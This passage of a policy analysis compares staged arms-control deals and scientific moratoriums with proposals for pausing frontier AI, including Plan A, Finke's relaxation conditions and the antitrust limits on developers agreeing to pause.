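The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea had one month to freeze its plutonium programme, which consisted of a working reactor at Yongbyon, two larger reactors under construction and a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons, to be built by a target date of 2003. It would also supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. Both governments would lower barriers to trade within three months.

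North Korea's hardest steps came last. It did not have to let inspectors establish how much plutonium it had already separated until a significant part of the new reactor project was complete. It would start sending away some 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for about five bombs, only when key nuclear components began to arrive. It would finish dismantling its old reactors when the new ones were complete. Until then, it could undo its main concession by breaking some seals and restarting the machinery, but the other side could not take back oil that North Korea had already burned.

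The Americans soon fell behind. Republicans hostile to the deal won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing, oil often arrived late, and Washington kept most of its trade sanctions until 2000. Builders did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed that the freeze held there, but they had no general right to search the rest of the country. After long negotiations, an American team visited a suspicious underground site at Kumchang-ri in 1999 and found empty tunnels. Meanwhile, North Korea was acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, another way to make a bomb that didn't require any of the frozen buildings.

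In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea with their evidence of uranium enrichment. They said North Korean officials admitted to it, which North Korea later denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of the year, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

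Critics of the deal conclude that North Korea never meant to give up nuclear weapons and took the oil while it looked for another way to build them. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, puts more of the blame on Washington. In *Hinge Points* (2023), he argues that Washington threw away a working freeze on plutonium in response to an enrichment programme that was much further from producing a bomb. Some American officials wanted the deal to end. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, wrote in his memoir that the enrichment intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for.

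Both explanations have good evidence, but they explain different things. The secret programme broke North Korea's promises, and the late reactors do not excuse it. But it did not force the United States to cut off the oil it was supplying in exchange for the freeze, which had kept North Korea from separating more plutonium for eight years. The staging failed at the later steps, because North Korea still had the rods when the deal collapsed and could soon turn them into bombs.

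### Iran and the sanctions waivers

Diplomats negotiating over Iran's nuclear program began with smaller steps. Under an interim deal of November 2013, Iran recovered $4.2 billion of its frozen oil revenue in eight instalments, some of them only after it had diluted part of its most highly enriched uranium. The deal held well enough that the parties extended it twice while negotiating the full agreement, which they reached in July 2015.

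The full agreement, between Iran and six powers including the United States and China, put most of the exchange into one large step. Iran first cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016, and the main nuclear sanctions ended the same day. The next major exchange was not due until October 2023, when the American government was to seek permanent repeal of its sanctions and Iran was to seek ratification of wider inspection rights. The limits on Iran's centrifuges were to last ten years, and those on its uranium stock fifteen.

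After the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could still have reinstalled its centrifuges, but it would have needed about a year to make enough material for a bomb, compared with two or three months before. The American concession was easier to reverse because the president had only waived the sanctions and had to renew the waivers every few months. The two sides also faced unequal penalties for breaking the deal. Any of the six powers could bring back United Nations sanctions without risking a veto if Iran cheated, but Iran could do little except stop complying if the United States did.

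The IAEA repeatedly found Iran within its limits, apart from two small overruns on heavy water in 2016. President Trump nevertheless withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed the sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in steps. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade and far above the deal's cap of 3.67 per cent.

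Trump said the deal was bad because its limits would expire, it left out missiles, and the money helped Iran arm its allies in the region. These complaints explain his opposition better than the timing of his exit, since the limits on centrifuges still had more than seven years to run. Supporters of the deal blame American politics, which fits the timing better, because no Republican senator had backed the agreement and a new president could withdraw from it alone. Iranian officials add that the promised benefits never fully arrived because foreign banks still feared other American sanctions. This weakened the deal's defenders in Tehran, but it cannot explain the breakdown, since Iran was still complying when the United States left.

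### Plan A

*AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to set out an AI agreement in stages, and it draws on this history. It is a year-by-year scenario of a deal, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Its members give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

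| When | What the United States and China do | What they could undo |
|---|---|---|
| 2029, for about six months | Stop new training, declare their chips, and refit existing data centres so that they can only run finished models | Training could restart, but each side would still know where the other's chips are |
| Early 2030s | Build new data centres that each other can inspect and destroy, publish AI research, and raise a shared ceiling on capabilities together | They could destroy the new data centres but not withdraw the published research |
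| Mid-2030s | Pause when AI matches the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment | Either could resume, with far more computing power than in 2029 |
| 2040 | Restart and build superintelligence | Probably nothing |

The two governments first agree between themselves, then bring in other countries over a year or two. Each regulates its own companies, and the two work together to verify what each allows. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who did some of the writing for the scenario, gives three reasons for not going more slowly. First, arms agreements break down (he cites the Iran deal, which he says "barely made it two years"). Second, a government might hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips, which by the group's estimate could produce a dangerous AI after more than a decade. Third, better chips and algorithms will eventually let small laboratories do what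 now takes a huge data centre.

Plan A's last step is its most dangerous. Whoever builds superintelligence first may no longer need the other side's cooperation, so each side is far more tempted to break the deal at this step than at earlier ones. The plan partly avoids the unravelling in the ten-step example because 2040 is not a deadline, and the pause may continue until alignment is solved. But Gan's model suggests that governments might stop supporting the monitoring long before a five-year pause ended.

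### Data centres as a bond

Plan A uses new data centres as collateral for the deal. The United States builds its own in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking its homeland. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving codes from the rival country. If the deal collapses, both sides are supposed to fall back to roughly the computing power they had in 2029.

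Tom Davidson doubts that they would carry out the threat, and in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* he calculates what would happen if they didn't. Computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The group estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, a runaway burst of AI improving AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2029 would therefore take about two weeks after a breakdown in 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast) and less than a day after one in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast).

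In the ten-step example, the victim loses nothing by collecting the cheat's bond. Here the victim would lose its own data centres too, because the cheat would retaliate. Forethought adds that both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and that this would wreck most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has 20 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35 per cent. If only the older chips survived, China would have 8 per cent and the United States 80.

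Kokotajlo answers that the punishment is meant to be expensive to use, so that nobody uses it in a trade dispute. He accepts that other countries might not dare to use it against an American president who claimed to have solved alignment. But he says they would hold back only if they thought the risk was fairly low, and the world would still have gained several years of research. This is a good answer for someone who, like him, expects disaster without a deal, but Davidson's objection still holds for someone who puts that risk at 10 per cent, because a failed Plan A could create a much faster race than the one it replaced.

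Davidson would do the reverse and stop building data centres while letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could always add computing power later, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centres. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers to add computing power, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because spare chips would let developers use a safer design even if it needed ten times as much computing. If the first steps should leave the most room to change course, Davidson has the better starting point.

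### Who decides between the steps

Even if the bond worked, the two governments would need some way to settle disputes without it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Plan A has none. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, and American regulators want to ban it but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree. The post questions whether the plan is to go through regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. It adds that experts may never agree that a piece of AI research amounts to an attack, whereas radar can detect an incoming missile.

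One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and still thought transparency without one was better than the present situation. That may be true, but a government about to place its data centres where a rival could destroy them will want to know what steps would come before an attack. The Iran deal at least had a joint commission and a timetable for resolving disputes, although these did not keep the United States in it.

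Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects more broadly that verification can show each government whether the other is complying, but gives neither a reason to keep complying as leaders, technology and relative power change. He also notes that, by the group's own assessment, core parts of the verification work are behind schedule or not yet begun. The group's war games support his point about changing leaders. Of about ten games that began with the two countries willing to try Plan A, roughly two ended badly after a new American administration lifted the limits and raced to superintelligence. In at least one of these, the players had restricted computing power without making research transparent, and had made little progress on alignment.

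China might also see no need for the deal. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably believe that waiting favours them, and that they would want an agreement only if they came to fear losing control of AI or realised that they could not catch up. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies before asking China to do the same, because China would take the request more seriously from a country whose own companies were already restricted. Osgood proposed a similar approach for the Cold War. Regulating first would help China catch up, though Kokotajlo expects the effect to be small because so much Chinese progress copies American work.

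### A halt with no planned restart

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues builds up to a halt that could last for decades, whereas Plan A uses its pauses to prepare for more capable AI. Scher and colleagues accept that governments won't sign the full treaty today, so they treat it as an end goal and set out stages for reaching it.

The chip controls begin with a search for existing chips. The political side starts with an Executive Council of the United States and China, which can admit other powerful states. A coalition then draws in the remaining countries with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, or with sanctions if the offers fail. Widening the agreement is urgent because Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think that if both countries paused, developers elsewhere would catch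 up in perhaps a couple of years. The parties can change the limits on training after the treaty takes effect.

The obligations therefore grow in stages, but the two leading powers get little new in return at each stage, because each is rewarded mainly by the other's restraint. This makes the treaty simpler than Plan A, and without a planned restart the parties have no final step to anticipate. It also leaves them with less to lose by withdrawing.

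Kokotajlo's main objection to a long shutdown is that it would probably collapse, after which companies would race again at full speed. A secret project would also have decades to catch up with countries that had paused. The Iran deal supports his pessimism, but *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that the American and Russian treaties limiting long-range nuclear weapons held for a few decades. Kokotajlo says he might switch to supporting a shutdown if he became convinced that such deals could last that long.

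Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They defend it by arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from other technologies. Plan A is more vulnerable than the treaty to advances in algorithms because it makes research public. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement warned that researchers could publish an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous AI would run on modest hardware. One of Plan A's authors replied that stopping researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but was open to stricter rules if governments would support them.

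Both designs start by locating chips, and smuggling could make them stall at this step. Kokotajlo notes that if China does not know where its smuggled chips are, it cannot prove that it has no secret project, even if it sincerely wants a deal. Either government could start looking for its own chips now without the other's consent, and it would concede nothing until it chose to share the list.

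## How a pause ends

A government or company that joins a pause will want to know how it can leave. Anthropic can restart its delayed training run as soon as it is satisfied with its progress on safety, because nobody else has to agree. Rivals who stop together need a condition for ending the pause that they can all recognise, and they may disagree about whether the danger has passed.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how to end a pause under a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. He calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and expects a series of small increases rather than one restart. He judges each type of condition by four criteria. Accuracy means the parties can meet the condition only by dealing with the risks, even if companies look for shortcuts or opponents try to block it. Verifiability means everyone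 can tell when the parties have met the condition. Preservation of sovereignty means a state can still leave if it changes its mind about AI. Precedent means earlier treaties used that type of condition successfully.

| What ends or loosens the pause | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
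| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

### Dates, votes, findings and withdrawals

Everyone can tell when a fixed end date has arrived, but the date has no connection to the danger. Finke considers a version in which the fixed period ends with a conference where the parties vote on an extension. A vote lets them consider new evidence, but it also gives lobbyists a date to aim for, and companies that expect the pause to lapse can use it to prepare for a faster restart. If the vote must be unanimous, a single party can end the pause by withholding its vote when the default is to lapse, or prolong it indefinitely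 when the default is to continue.

The parties could instead wait for a council of experts to judge what Finke calls preparedness, which combines safety research with society's ability to cope with AI. If they asked the council to estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, it might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the governments that appointed it, and those governments would resent losing the decision. Narrower questions would make such disagreements less likely. For example, the council could publish a list of technical problems and wait for solutions, as mathematicians do with prize problems. But the most reassuring item on such a list would be a proof that a system is safe, which many developers think is unachievable.

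Tying the end of a pause to a measured condition leaves less to judgement, but the measurement can mislead. Finke describes a test in which paid attackers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of an AI system. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have relaxed them too early.

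Using accident counts to decide when a pause ends is no safer. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose. A year with few incidents under a cap is also weak evidence about the more powerful models that the cap forbids. Finke makes both points, so his medium rating for accuracy seems generous.

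Withdrawal ends the pause for one party and often, in practice, for all. If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars members from withdrawing alone unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also allow them to withdraw in narrow cases. Finke thinks such a change might occur if a country outside an AI treaty had a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

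His survey of older agreements covers arms control, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the agreements sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The lack of such criteria is less surprising given that the parties meant several of these treaties to be permanent. The ban on germ weapons, for example, was not meant to be lifted once making them became safe. Moratoriums on research are a closer comparison for an AI pause, since researchers usually do want to resume.

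### Finke's five-year plan

Finke recommends that the cap last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. These conditions would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

Finke takes the idea from the ozone negotiations. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments committed to research on ozone depletion, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion, he would impose the limits at once and leave only the conditions for later.

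The plan postpones the hardest decision, so the table has no accuracy rating for it. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that the agreement of some signatories could be enough to move to the next phase. That would remove the veto, but the powers most likely to use it are also the ones whose participation matters most.

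Finke's preference for conditions based on preparedness depends on how he ranks the criteria: accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He does not turn his ratings into numbers. If high counts as 2, medium as 1 and low as 0, the fixed time limit leads progress in preparedness by 5 points to 4 when all criteria have equal weight. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, preparedness leads by 13 points to 9.

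The ranking depends on his assumptions about the signatories, which are the NATO countries and China. He assumes that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect large economic benefits from it. Both beliefs make an accurate condition more valuable. He also assumes that they cannot switch off each other's chips, so a state that breaks the treaty mainly loses reputation. A state that felt trapped could then cheat, which is why he ranks sovereignty so high. Governments that feared AI less, or trusted each other less, might reasonably prefer a plain expiry date.

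Finke's proposed treaty would let a signatory withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If a signatory gave notice on the first day of construction, it would be free to exceed the cap by the time the data centre was ready. If it discovered the project two months late, it would still be bound by the cap for two months after the data centre opened. Faster construction could also leave it bound after the opening.

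Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. The remaining signatories might want longer, because they would have to prepare for a former partner's return to the race as well as for the outsider.

If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. But that treaty is better evidence for delaying withdrawal than for forbidding it, because it let any member end it after about 14 years, without giving a reason, on two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

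### The recombinant DNA moratorium

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gathered a small group in April 1974, and their open letter appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July. They asked colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other inserted DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. For most other animal DNA they asked only for caution.

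When the group proposed the moratorium, it also planned how to end it. An encyclopedia entry, *Asilomar Conference*, lists the group's other two recommendations: an international meeting, and a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, that would draft guidelines. NIH set up the committee within three months. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". But nobody inspected laboratories, so that judgement can rest only on the absence of known breaches.

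In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and journalists. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the meeting "contentious and grueling". James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without new rules. Most participants instead agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk work could go ahead with ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They continued to put off a few of the most dangerous experiments.

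The moratorium lasted seven months. Researchers then worked under the Asilomar recommendations until June 1976, when NIH issued detailed guidelines that set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and banned several classes of experiment. As evidence grew that common experiments were safe, NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, much as Finke proposes to raise a computing cap in steps.

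### The pause on virus research

In October 2014, the US government used its control of funding more directly by stopping new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily transmitted between mammals through the air, according to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. Officials also asked researchers with existing grants to pause such experiments voluntarily. Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies* traces the decision to safety incidents at federal laboratories.

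The government set no end date and said the pause would last until it had adopted a new policy. During the pause, its biosecurity advisers held public meetings, and NIH commissioned a long analysis of risks and benefits. In December 2017 the health department issued a framework for reviewing grants for research that could create enhanced pandemic pathogens. NIH lifted the pause the same day, more than three years after it began (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

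Under the framework, officials could approve a project, add conditions or refuse it. Experts welcomed the change, but CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that some still wanted to know how scientists should publish dangerous findings. Few projects reached the reviewers. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the federal office for public health emergencies, lists four, two of which had lost funding for the disputed experiments under the pause. Such research may be rare, or funding agencies may have read the definition narrowly. Critics later pointed to coronavirus research in Wuhan, which NIH had helped to fund without sending it for this review.

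The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. The day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered a new pause on dangerous virus research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. If a pause can't end until officials meet a condition, they can prolong it simply by working slowly. The rules that ended the first pause were also not trusted enough to survive a change of government.

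### The nuclear test moratorium

In the summer of 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva to study whether governments could detect nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. Both countries and Britain, the only other nuclear power, hurried through more tests before talks opened on 31 October.

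In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower also proposed that the pause could continue year by year if an inspection system was working and the parties were making progress on wider arms control. The parties never installed one, so neither side had a record of compliance to consider when the first year ended. Eisenhower extended the pause by two months, over the Defense Department's objections. Then his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) announced that it would expire on 31 December. After that the United States was free to test, though it promised to announce any resumption in advance. It did not test for the next 20 months, with no fixed term and no inspection of the other side.

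The parties had not settled what counted as a test either. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how the Los Alamos weapons laboratory discovered in 1959 that some bombs might produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. To investigate, the laboratory set off ordinary explosives around small amounts of uranium or plutonium. Eisenhower secretly approved the work, and officials ruled that it was "not a nuclear weapon test". The largest of the laboratory's 35 experiments released nuclear energy equal to less than half a pound of explosive. The experiments did not undermine the substance of the bargain, but there were no Soviet inspectors to check them, and inspectors might not have accepted Washington's private definition of a test.

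The negotiators in Geneva came close to an agreement in the spring of 1960, but they still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and relations worsened.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided in July 1961 to resume nuclear testing. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, the physicist Andrei Sakharov was the only person to object openly when Khrushchev announced the decision at a Kremlin meeting. The decision became public on 30 August, two days before the first explosion. More than 40 tests followed within about two months. The United States conducted an underground test in mid-September but did not resume atmospheric testing until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union.

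A week into the tests, Khrushchev defended them to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. In the Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), he complains that France had gone on testing throughout, that the Soviet Union had tested less than the West, and that American inspection amounted to espionage. France was the sort of outsider Finke worries about. But Khrushchev wanted Nehru's sympathy, and France had first tested a bomb 18 months earlier, so the Berlin crisis and pressure from his own generals probably mattered more to the timing.

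In a televised address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He also said the United States could not protect itself by staying ready to test, because good scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen. Thorn and Westervelt support this second point, reporting that much of the testing team at Los Alamos had moved to other work in less than a year. As weapons scientists they had an interest in testing, but teams do lose skill during any long pause. For the same reason, a four-month notice period would give little protection if one party had prepared in secret before giving notice.

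The treaty that the three powers signed in August 1963 did not ban underground tests, because the powers still could not agree on inspections. The moratorium did lead to a narrower rule, but only after the two superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons during 1961 and 1962.

### Why two pauses produced rules first

People began working on a replacement early in all three pauses, and the nuclear negotiators held 353 sessions. NIH could adopt guidelines over the objections of scientists who depended on its money, and the government could do the same for virus research. In Geneva, however, each of the three powers could refuse a replacement. Finke's organisation would be in the Geneva negotiators' position, because the signatories would have to accept its conditions. A national government regulating its own AI companies would be closer to NIH.

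Research during the pauses also had different effects. Biologists developed ways to contain their experiments, which gave cautious and impatient colleagues something to agree on. In Geneva, new American data suggested that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The data were wrong, but they widened the dispute over inspection. Research during an AI pause could make agreement easier if it produced safeguards that developers could use, or harder if it produced more reasons to doubt the existing ones.

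Biologists also had little to gain by cheating in secret. A scientist who broke the moratorium could get credit only by publishing results, which would reveal the breach. The Soviet Union could gain from its preparations while hiding them, and an AI company could likewise use a secretly trained model to improve its products or research.

The scientists at Asilomar were few, largely trusted one another and had little money at stake, which makes Asilomar harder to use as a model for AI. Berg's group could reach most of the relevant laboratories with one letter and seat the leading researchers in one hall. There was some commercial interest. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew of the plan. But Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976, so no firm had to give up its income while the scientists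 deliberated.

The later pause on virus research partly answers the objection. Virologists were openly divided, but the government still paused the work and then set up a system of review. However, that research earned little money, and the government paid for most of it. The 1976 guidelines bound scientists who took NIH money, while private companies could choose whether to follow them. The largest AI developers are private companies that pay for their own research, so a government could not stop them by withholding grants.

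## Who must join, and whether rivals may lawfully agree

AI developers could also agree among themselves to stop. But an agreement between competitors to hold back a product may be illegal, and any developer that stays out can use the delay to catch up.

### Why a joint delay may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains how courts apply it. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without weighing any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to delay a model limits its development and supply, so a court could well treat it as a restriction of output. Customers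 can also sue the companies for three times their losses.

In Europe, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It covers foreign companies whose agreements affect the European market, and fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. An agreement is exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. A pause that included every leading developer might fail the last condition, though the companies would still compete on price and service.

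Both laws require some understanding between the companies, so a developer that stops on its own generally breaks neither. A conditional offer is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. Valassis's chief executive had used a call with analysts to offer the company's only rival a truce in their price war. The FTC treated the offer itself as unfair competition. A developer that publicly promises to slow down if its rivals do the same makes a similar offer, although its purpose is different.

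Asking the government to impose a limit is legally much safer for rivals than agreeing on one themselves. The US Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may jointly ask for rules that restrict competition, and that principle would protect the employees' statement of July 2026.

### Four ways to pause together

Alaga and Schuett proposed four versions of a coordinated pause, in which one model's failed safety test stops work on similar models. Felstead applies American law to all four.

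| Version | Felstead's view of the legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure | Little, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Developers sign a contract with each other | Considerable, since courts may condemn it *per se* |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | Still a concern, but there is an argument for the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | None |

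Companies that hire a shared auditor still face an antitrust problem, because one company's failed test would hold back another's product. American courts can treat separate contracts with a common partner as a single agreement among rivals. In 2015 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had used such contracts to organise a conspiracy among book publishers.

Felstead thinks the companies could ask for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and applied fixed tests without discretion. The closest precedent is a 1984 college football case, in which the Supreme Court declined to condemn the league's restrictions *per se* because a league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. The comparison helps AI developers only a little, because they can sell models without agreeing to pause. The league also lost under the rule of reason.

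OpenAI's charter raises the same issue. The company promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other company would presumably have to accept the assistance, and Felstead thinks a court might then find that the two had made an anticompetitive agreement. The charter defines the trigger so loosely that the promise may never take effect.

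### When safety is the reason for the agreement

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court ruled that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that judges could not reopen the question for each industry.

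Amodei similarly argues that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom on safety. That may be true, but an American court would be reluctant to accept it as a reason for rivals to stop competing. Lawyers defending a pause would have to show that it helps competition, perhaps by setting a standard that lets customers trust the products. Courts allow industries to set safety standards jointly if the process is fair and the decisions have technical merit. A standard for securing model weights would fit that description better than an agreed date for the next training run.

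In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers had met to discuss systems that remove nitrogen oxides with a liquid called AdBlue, and had agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology made this possible. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total and spared Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. It had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, and it reduced the fines partly for that reason.

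The Commission's decision against the carmakers shows that rivals can form an illegal cartel by agreeing not to outdo each other, even if they never discuss prices. It doesn't settle how the Commission would treat an AI pause, because the carmakers' agreement made their products dirtier, whereas a pause would be meant to make AI safer. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a common standard for the AdBlue filler neck.

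An older European case is more encouraging for a pause. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission exempted an agreement among appliance makers to stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines. It counted both buyers' savings on electricity and the wider benefit of less pollution. AI developers could try to make a similar argument, although customers waiting for a delayed model would not get lower bills in return.

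The third case shows how an administration can use competition law against a deal it dislikes. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut new cars' emissions faster than the Trump administration's planned rules would require. Within weeks, the Justice Department opened an inquiry into whether the four had illegally agreed with each other. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, a department lawyer, later told Congress that officials had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The head of the antitrust division denied that politics had played any part. The department never ruled on the merits, so the case clarifies little about the law, but California's participation did not protect the companies from investigation.

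### Making an agreement lawful

Developers that want to agree on a slower pace have several ways to reduce the risk, most of which Felstead discusses.

| Remedy | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter | A statement of whether the department intends to sue | The department can change its mind, and customers can still sue |
| Registration as a joint research venture | The rule of reason, and ordinary rather than triple damages | The statute excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product |
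| A new statutory exemption | Lasting protection, if Congress drafts it broadly enough | Congress has to pass it |
| A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defence for companies acting under a plan the president approves | The president has to want it |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which governs joint research ventures, probably already covers shared safety tests. Felstead suggests amending it to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a different exemption, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. It would protect exchanges of "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. A company that tells its rivals about a failed test would probably qualify, but a joint decision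 to stop training probably doesn't count as information or assistance.

The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise finds that the existing protections are only partial, and advises companies to involve the government. The most direct way to do this would be through Section 708, which the federal government used in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of protective equipment during the pandemic. American remedies would not protect the developers in Europe, where they would still need to satisfy Article 101.

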